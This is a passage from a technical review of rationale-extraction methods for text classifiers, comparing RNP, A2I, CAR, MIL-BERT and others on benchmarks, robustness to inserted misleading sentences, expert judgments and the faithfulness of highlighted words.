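A2I's gain for hotel service shrinks from 13.6 points in the first comparison to 0.3 in the second, and its gain for appearance from 9.0 to 0.6. The selection rate also rises from about 10% to 15%, which explains some of the change in the scores themselves. But A2I was ahead by 4.1 points for appearance even at a rate of 20% in the first comparison, so the rate alone is unlikely to explain why its lead nearly disappears. Three of the four differences in the second comparison are smaller than the standard deviation of at least one of the two methods. The fourth, a gain of 0.9 for cleanliness, is about the same size as the variation.

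### Comparison with a language model

Both of these papers also compare their methods with llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a general-purpose language model. Liu and colleagues prompted it with one positive and one negative review, each with its rationale, and had it label a new review and quote its own rationale. In a separate test, they tuned it on the class labels, without marked rationales, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added weights. The table gives F1 against human marks, with A2I selecting about 10% of the words.

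| Dataset | Llama, two examples | Llama, tuned | RNP with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 15.7% | 60.2% | 57.8% |
| Beer, smell | 20.6% | 59.8% | 66.6% |
| Beer, palate | 16.4% | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| Hotel, location | 51.6% | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| Hotel, service | 48.3% | 53.3% | 47.1% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 41.1% | 39.9% | 36.4% |

A2I beats the better version of Llama on three datasets and loses to it on the other three, although A2I's networks are far smaller. Liu and colleagues conclude that Llama has no overwhelming advantage.

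The model probably scored low on beer with two examples because it misunderstood the task. In one published case, it should have explained the appearance rating but quoted praise for the taste, the aftertaste and the beer overall. A clearer prompt might have prevented this. The tuning may not have worked well either. About half of the tuned model's answers on two hotel datasets did not state a class, so Liu and colleagues did not report its accuracy.

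The language model was also allowed to choose the length of its rationales. For beer appearance, the tuned model had a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 46.2%. Since people marked 18.5% of the words, it must have selected about 46.2 × 18.5/86.3 = 9.9% of the text. Even a perfect selection of that length could not have an F1 above roughly 70%. N2R reached 72.7% in the other paper, but it selected 14.8% of the words, so much of its lead over Llama comes from length. On hotel service, the tuned model selected about 6% of the words with a precision of 77.3%, while A2I selected nearly twice as many with a precision of 46.8%.

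This was the smallest of the Llama 3.1 models that Meta released in 2024, with 8 billion parameters compared with 405 billion for the largest. Much stronger models have come out since, so the comparison does not show how well a current leading model would find the marked passages. A language model also reads the whole review before it answers, so its quotation does not guarantee that the other words played no part in the prediction.

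### Adding a misleading sentence

Another way to test a rationale extractor is to insert a sentence that should not affect the label and check whether the extractor selects it. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) did this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, for example by adding "The tea looks horrible" to a review that praises a beer's appearance. If the extractor leaves the sentence out of its rationale, the sentence does not reach the predictor.

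They tested the information bottleneck method of Paranjape and colleagues and SPECTRA, both rebuilt on BERT, against a BERT classifier that reads the full text. They inserted the sentences only at test time. Random words and unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered every system's score by only one or two points, but sentences written to mislead lowered scores far more. The table shows scores with and without a misleading sentence, averaged over inserting it at the beginning and at the end. The scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset scored by F1.

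| Dataset | Full text | Bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the attack lowers the extractors' scores less than the full-text classifier's on four of the five datasets. But the extractors often start from a lower score. After the attack, the beer reviews are the only dataset where both extractors clearly outperform the full-text classifier. The bottleneck method also outperforms it on FEVER, while both extractors still do worse on SQuAD.

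When Chen and colleagues inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" into hotel reviews, the bottleneck method selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. Its generator had learned to select words about cleanliness whether or not they described the hotel. When the adjective was "old" or "new", the method still selected it half the time. The version trained on beer reviews selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea in only 20.5% of cases.

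Measuring overlap with the words people marked would not have revealed this weakness. On the hotel reviews, the attack lowered the bottleneck method's accuracy by almost 35 points, but its F1 against the human marks fell only from 23.5% to 22.6%. The generator still selected nearly as many of the marked words, but one extra adjective was enough to change the prediction.

Training on human rationales also did not make the bottleneck method more robust. On MultiRC, it raised F1 against human marks from 15.8% to 36.1%, but the generator selected the misleading inserted sentence 58.7% of the time, up from 35.8%. The inserted sentences resemble the question, which may make them look like the evidence people mark. On SQuAD, the bottleneck method's score fell to 40.9 when the inserted sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

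Chen and colleagues reduced the damage by inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalising the generator for selecting them. Even though these sentences were unrelated to the texts, the version trained on human rationales then lost 3.9 points under attack on FEVER instead of 8.8.

These tests mostly check whether the prediction stays the same. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) tests whether adversarial attacks change the rationale, and finds existing models fragile on five datasets.

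### Rationales judged by legal experts

Anyone who knows a little about beer can judge a rationale for the beer reviews. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied a harder case, decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Their methods are post-hoc. They first trained a classifier, LEGAL-BERT, to predict whether the court found a violation, and then extracted fragments to explain its predictions. They did not train a generator and predictor together, so their results bear on rationale extractors only indirectly.

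One study compared two methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC adjusts a mask for each document so that the visible words preserve the classifier's prediction and the hidden words do not. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and keeps the fragments whose removal changes the prediction most. One expert marked rationales in ten cases. A second expert, who saw only the extracted passages, judged whether each set supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient for one. ISR failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC in seven.

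Yet MaRC had done best on normalised versions of the ERASER scores, which compare each change in confidence with the change caused by hiding the whole text. In the invented beer review, if the first classifier gives a blank text a probability of 0.50, normalised sufficiency is (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.89 and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.45 = 0.67. Higher is better for both. MaRC scored 0.61 and 0.78, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random highlights. MaRC optimises both properties directly, which makes these results less surprising.

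The expert's main complaint was that many passages made no sense. They included fragments such as "stated that, based" and strings of dates and case numbers, and some stopped just before the important fact. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long passages that kept the order of events. These human rationales totalled 3,959 tokens in 91 passages, compared with 5,183 tokens in 168 passages for MaRC.

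A rationale extractor that penalizes fragmentation should produce fewer such fragments, so the failure rates may not apply to it. The study also covers only ten cases and relies on one judge. The gap between the scores and the expert's verdict is still relevant, because a classifier's confidence can depend on fragments that mean nothing to a reader. The automatic measures also disagreed with each other. When Namazov and colleagues removed equal shares of the text and retrained the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC.

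Their work also found that, in an earlier collection of the court's cases, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations were labelled correctly. The court had declared most of the others inadmissible without deciding whether a violation had occurred. An extractor trained on those labels could be very accurate by selecting signs of inadmissibility, so accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. Its rationales would overlap little with a lawyer's marks, and reading them would have exposed the faulty labels.

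Because experts are expensive, Namazov and colleagues tried to replace the second expert with language models. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the expert on sufficiency with a kappa of only 0.40. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.71, because there were just 30 sets of passages to judge.

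## What the selected words explain and where they mislead

A lawyer or doctor who reads a rationale wants to know what it reveals about the prediction. The method guarantees one thing exactly. If f is the predictor, M the mask and X the text, the prediction is

ŷ = f(M ⊙ X)

so the predictor's output depends on the text only through the masked input. Two reviews with the same masked input get the same prediction, whatever their other words are. The masked input contains the selected words and, if zeros replace the rest, also their positions and the length of the text.

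This guarantee only excludes words. It does not mean that the predictor used every selected word, because a network can ignore part of its input. *Learn from A Rationalist* therefore goes too far in describing the selected features as the ones actually used for the prediction. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the unselected words made no difference. The mask comes from the generator g, so the whole system computes

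ŷ = f(g(X) ⊙ X)

and the text enters twice. In the ruby review, replacing "delicious" with "awful" cannot affect the predictor as long as the mask stays the same. But the generator reads that word too, and it may now select a different phrase, which can change the predicted rating.

### Where the mask has to go

The guarantee holds only if the system removes words before any layer mixes information between positions. Jain and colleagues point out that a transformer or a two-way recurrent network can carry information from any word into any other word's vector, so if words are masked after such a layer, the remaining vectors can still contain information from them.

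A two-word text can show this. In this example, a single number represents each word, with 1 for "good", 1 for "very" and −3 for "not". One attention layer replaces each number with the average of both words' numbers. The generator selects only "good", and the table shows the number that the predictor receives for it.

| | "very good" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Mask before the attention layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
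| Mask after the attention layer | 1 | −1 |

The predictor can distinguish the two texts only with the late mask, not the early one, although the reader sees the same highlighted word in both cases. A real transformer has many such layers and long vectors, which can let through far more information about the masked words.

Bastings and colleagues meet this condition by multiplying each word's original vector by its mask value before the predictor's recurrent layer. *Learn from A Rationalist* does the same with transformers, masking the word vectors before adding the vectors that encode position. The predictor therefore receives the position of each unselected word, but no information about which word it was.

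The mask values must also be exactly 0 or 1 when the system makes its prediction, and HardKuma can break this condition by producing fractional values. Words with a value of 0 still don't reach the predictor, but the values of the other words give it extra information from the generator.

### The generator may already have decided

Zheng and colleagues argue that a rationale model can be as opaque as an ordinary classifier. In their example, an ordinary classifier reads a whole review and labels it. A simple rule then selects the three most positive words if the label is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative, and a second classifier predicts the label from those three words. For the ruby review, the rationale might be "pleasant", "delicious" and "happiness". These words look sensible, but the first classifier chose the label before they were selected, and nobody knows what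 it based that choice on. A single network could learn to imitate the first two steps, and it would look like any other generator.

Zheng and colleagues compare the rationale to the internal vector that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. Images with similar content get similar vectors, but researchers don't usually treat the vector as an explanation, because they don't understand how the network produced it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a rationale without understanding how the model selected it is hardly different from accepting a black-box prediction.

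Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give an invented example in which the highlighted word hides an objectionable decision. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. The system wrongly predicts a negative review and highlights "disappointed". The generator has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But the generator was also trained on human rationales, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so it learned to pass along "disappointed" instead. A reader would think the system had innocently misunderstood one word and would have no reason to suspect a bias.

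This differs from degeneration because the selected word really is a sign of a negative review. Selecting it would even increase the rationale's overlap with the words people marked.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested how much masks reveal in practice by training a separate network to guess each system's prediction from the mask alone, without any words. The table shows how often it was right.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' method | HardKuma | FRESH |
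|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| News topics | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |

Every figure is above chance, but as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this does not show that the predictors use the masks. If critics tend to put complaints at the end of a review, words selected for their content will also reveal the label by their position. FRESH trains its second classifier after the selection is complete, so the selector and classifier cannot learn a shared code, yet its masks are still somewhat informative about the label. The chance figures also assume that a system predicts all classes equally often.

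### What readers assume about a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to how people interpret a highlight. A reader may see it as a summary, prepared before the decision and containing everything the decision needed, or as evidence, picked out afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. They argue that a generator trained on the task's labels guarantees neither. It may decide first and select words afterwards, so the highlight may not be a neutral summary. The final prediction comes from the selected words alone, so the highlight isn't evidence for an earlier decision by the predictor either.

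The masked input is sufficient in a literal sense, because the predictor made its decision from that input alone. But a reader who calls a phrase sufficient usually means that its words justify the label, and the formula does not guarantee this. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) similarly distinguishes evidence from its interpretation. On that account, the highlighted words have no meaning as an explanation until someone interprets them, and only the interpretation can match or contradict what people expect.

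The predictor may also use the words in a way readers would not guess. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a predictor that has learned to recognise complaints and treats positive as the default class. It can label a review positive because the rationale contains no complaints, so the generator can select almost any harmless words from positive reviews. The predictor's inference is reasonable, but the highlighted words are not the reason for the label. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not show why a rationale was selected or how the predictor uses it.

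Readers cannot detect such problems from how natural a passage sounds. In Jain and colleagues' study of film reviews, people rated the readability of randomly chosen unbroken passages at 3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for passages that human annotators had marked as reasons. They were also similarly confident in guessing the label, at 3.18 and 3.44 out of 4 respectively.

A rationale may not show what an ordinary full-text classifier relies on, because the extractor learns from the labels, not from that classifier's predictions.

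Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. In their scheme, *predict-select-verify*, a classifier first predicts a label from the full text. A selector then looks for words that lead the same classifier to the same label, and the system checks that they do. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But the scheme no longer guarantees that the unselected words had no effect on the prediction, since the classifier has read the full text.

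Zheng and colleagues object that this requires running the classifier on texts with missing words, where its predictions may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce that risk by including randomly masked texts in the classifier's training. The two groups also disagree about whether selection or prediction should come first. Zheng and colleagues want the words selected first, by a generator that people can understand and that collects the evidence for all sides.

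### Swapping words that should not matter

If people understood a generator, they could predict how its selections respond to small changes to the text. Zheng and colleagues tested this on film-review sentences in five classes, with one model trained by REINFORCE and one HardKuma model, each selecting about a quarter of the words. They replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a near-synonym, such as "narrative" for "story". They used BERT to propose words that fitted the sentence and a dictionary of synonyms to remove those with a different meaning. Graduate students checked 100 of the swaps and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment. They considered the original rationale still adequate in all 91.

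The analysis covers only swaps that left the predicted class unchanged. Each word that enters or leaves the rationale counts as a change. The last row follows from the published frequencies.

| | REINFORCE | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that changed the rationale | 22.6% | 33.5% |
| Share of changes at the swapped word | 78.3% | 29.6% |
| Changes at other words, per 100 swaps | about 5 | about 30 |

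A change at the swapped word is often reasonable, since "solid" is weaker praise than "strong". Changes elsewhere are harder to explain, and they were about six times as frequent for HardKuma as for the other model, though HardKuma was more accurate (47.3% against 43.3%). Some of this difference in frequency may arise because every nonzero mask value counts as a selected word, so a small shift in a mask value can count as a change.

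Zheng and colleagues then showed students with machine-learning training ten examples of a model's selections before and after a swap. The students had to tell the model's real selections from a mismatched pair in 20 further cases. They gave 45 correct answers out of 80, where guessing would give 40. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 67%, so the study shows that the students didn't understand the generator well, though they may have understood it a little.

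### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the method can accept all these examples and still argue that they don't show how a generator usually behaves. HardKuma's high precision on the beer reviews would be surprising if the generator mostly sent arbitrary signals. That precision does not rule out codes or a hidden decision like the one in the "Iran" example, but an evaluator trained on random subsets can test for many codes.

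The instability can also have a harmless explanation. If "funny" and "charming" both indicate a positive review and the length limit leaves room for only one, a tiny change can switch the selection from one to the other. Each rationale still correctly shows what the predictor received. Zheng and colleagues did not run the same test on post-hoc highlights, so their results don't show that rationale extraction is less stable than the alternatives.

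The exclusion guarantee also has some value, and Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they equate a rationale with no explanation. However, the guarantee is less reassuring for sensitive attributes, because a generator that reads a person's sex can convey it by selecting other facts, as Merlin did in the census experiment by Wäldchen and colleagues. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires either removing the information from the generator's input as well or testing whether the prediction changes when only that attribute changes.

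### Words that speak against the label

Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a real Amazon review of a book holder. The reviewer calls it nice, strong and sturdy, but a little too expensive, with clamps that tend to fall off. They imagine a system that predicts "positive" and highlights only "nice". The word supports the label, and the predictor used it, but the reader learns nothing about the complaints or how they affected the prediction. The ordinary training objective encourages such one-sided selections because words that point to the wrong label increase the predictor's error.

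Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, developed a method called CAR that selects a separate rationale for each class. For the positive class, it has three components:

- A *factual generator* selects words from reviews that really are positive.
- A *counterfactual generator* selects words from negative reviews, trying to make them look like a selection from a positive one.
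- A *discriminator* reads a selection and estimates the probability that it came from the factual generator.

The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of selection apart. Both generators learn to make selections to which it assigns a high probability, subject to the usual limits on length and fragmentation. The negative class has three matching components.

Suppose "excellent" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, and both classes are equally common. If the factual generator selects it wherever it can, the counterfactual generator can do so in only 10% of negative reviews. The discriminator then gives "excellent" a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% probability of being a factual selection. A comma appears in nearly every review of both classes, so the counterfactual generator can match any pattern of selecting commas, and the discriminator gives a probability of 50%. The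 factual generator therefore does better with "excellent". The attacker in A2I later used the same principle.

Chang and colleagues prove that the best factual generator selects words that are more common in its own class and informative about it. They assume a review is an unordered collection of words that occur independently once the label is known. The proof therefore doesn't cover phrases such as "not good", and their conclusion that CAR cannot degenerate holds only under these assumptions.

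One network serves as both generators for a class, with the true label as an extra input during training. At test time the label is unknown, so CAR runs both classes' networks in factual mode and produces one highlight for each class. The user specifies which class the highlight should support. CAR therefore shows the evidence in a text for each label, but not how a classifier weighed the two sides.

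### Results for both sides

Chang and colleagues collected Amazon reviews with separate lists headed "pros" and "cons", which gave them reference rationales for both labels. For the true label, with about 20% of the words selected, CAR's F1 was 43.6% on books and 46.4% on electronics, compared with 29.5% and 31.3% for RNP. For the opposite label, they compared CAR with generators trained to explain a fixed classifier that reads the full text. On books, CAR had slightly higher precision (72.2% against 70.2%) but a lower F1 (31.5% against 47.4%), largely because it selected about half as many words. These figures are each method's best test result over several settings, so they are all probably somewhat optimistic.

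Crowd workers saw only the words selected from beer reviews and guessed both the sentiment and the aspect. When CAR selected words to support the opposite label, a guess counted as correct if the worker named that label's sentiment. Random guesses would get both sentiment and aspect right 16.7% of the time.

| Aspect | True label, both correct: RNP | True label, both correct: CAR | Opposite label: sentiment | Opposite label: aspect | Opposite label: both |
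|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 54% | 59% | 68% | 58% | 41% |
| Smell | 57% | 42% | 59% | 17% | 13% |
| Palate | 50% | 68% | 69% | 51% | 43% |

CAR often convinced people of the opposite sentiment by selecting words about something else. This was worst for smell, where its F1 for the true label was also far below RNP's (40.1% against 57.3%). Chang and colleagues suggest that the marked smell passages often mix praise and criticism, so a rationale for one side can match only part of them. The target length also makes the generator select words even if the reviewer had no complaint about the smell, which adds to the problem.

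A highlight for the opposite label can also create false evidence by leaving out a word that changes the meaning. The instructions to workers included a warning that the masking might hide the "not" in "This is not bad", which would make mild praise sound negative. A reader should therefore check any counterargument from CAR against the full text.

Jacovi and Goldberg offer another way to examine contrary evidence, starting with the class the user expected. The user marks words that seem to support that class. If the classifier predicts the class from those words alone, a search finds the smallest addition that restores its original prediction. In one example, a classifier labelled a business story about Siemens as science and technology. It predicted business from the article's body without the headline, but adding back just "Siemens" or "Users" restored the error. This method identifies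 the words that changed the prediction, which two separate highlights cannot do.

### Selectors that agree with themselves

*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) describes a system for long documents that makes the selection much easier to understand. The system divides a document into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a language model turns each excerpt into a vector separately. In the main version, a linear layer scores every excerpt for every class, and the highest-scoring excerpt for a class determines the document's score for that class.

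The system processes each document twice during training. The first pass finds the highest-scoring excerpts without storing the values needed to compute the gradient, and the second computes the gradient from those excerpts alone. This saves much memory, but it works only if the selector is *idempotent*, meaning that it returns the same excerpts when it runs on its own output. Deleting the unselected excerpts then changes neither the selection nor the prediction. An ordinary generator might select different words if it received only its own rationale.

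Idempotence alone does not answer the objection that the generator decides the label. Suppose the generator selects the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one, and passes only that word to the predictor. When the generator is run again on that one word, it must return the same word, which is both first and last, so this code is also idempotent.

MIL-BERT's stronger protection comes from using the same score for selection and classification. Suppose the best excerpts in a news source's articles score 2.1 for left-wing bias, 0.4 for neutral and 1.7 for right-wing bias. The system then gives left-wing bias a probability of 54% and right-wing bias 36%. Each excerpt's score depends only on its own text, and only the highest score for each class counts. Raising another excerpt's left-wing score from 1.0 to 1.9 would therefore not affect the prediction unless the score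 went on to pass 2.1. There is no separate generator that could classify the document and then signal the result to the classifier. The reader also sees the strongest excerpt for each class, including the classes the system did not predict.

This answers the objection for the choice between excerpts, but not for the words inside them. A whole beer review usually fits into one excerpt, so MIL-BERT would highlight all of it. Cadigan and colleagues use integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, to find out why an excerpt scored highly. In one excerpt from a left-leaning source, the method attributed the score largely to "fossil fuel industry", but this attribution is also an estimate. A second version of the system arranges its selections like a decision tree, and its scores no longer correspond directly to classes. Cadigan and colleagues did not test either version for hidden codes.

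The approach also assumes that a few excerpts are enough. It beat the best earlier results for predicting a celebrity's gender (F1 of 0.783 against 0.726) and occupation (0.549 against 0.515) from their tweets. It did worse on age and degree of fame, which a single passage may not reveal. An excerpt that determines a collection's label also may not fit that label itself. The model trained on the bias of whole news sources reached an F1 of 0.87 for sources, but only 0.39 for individual articles.

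### Reading one highlighted phrase

Chang and colleagues print a review by someone who rated a beer's appearance positively and disliked almost everything else. The reviewer compares the colour to used motor oil and describes "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". The reviewer calls the taste "slightly sour nothing" and describes a "really light body like water". Suppose an ordinary generator, with binary masks applied before any mixing, selects the ten words about the foam, and the predictor predicts a positive appearance rating.

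A reader can conclude that the predictor did not receive the words about motor oil, the sour taste or the watery body. It produced a positive rating from ten words and their positions, and it would give the same rating to any review with the same masked input.

The reader cannot conclude that the motor oil was irrelevant, because the phrase was part of the generator's input and the generator might have selected different words without it. Changing the colour to gold and running both networks again would show whether that change affects the selection or the prediction.

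The predictor plausibly relied on the words "excellent" and "frothy", but it could instead have learned that a selection near the start of a review signals a positive rating. Moving the phrase to another position, or removing "excellent" from it, would help distinguish these explanations. Even if the words did matter, they might be a shortcut in the training data, and a classifier that reads full reviews might rely on different words.

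The highlight also doesn't show that the reviewer had no complaint about the beer's looks. When Chang and colleagues ran CAR on this review, it selected the phrase about the watery body as evidence for a negative appearance rating. That phrase sounds negative, but it describes how the beer feels in the mouth. Neither of CAR's highlights includes the mention of motor oil, which could be a complaint or an admiring description of a very dark beer. Readers need the full review to have a chance of telling which.
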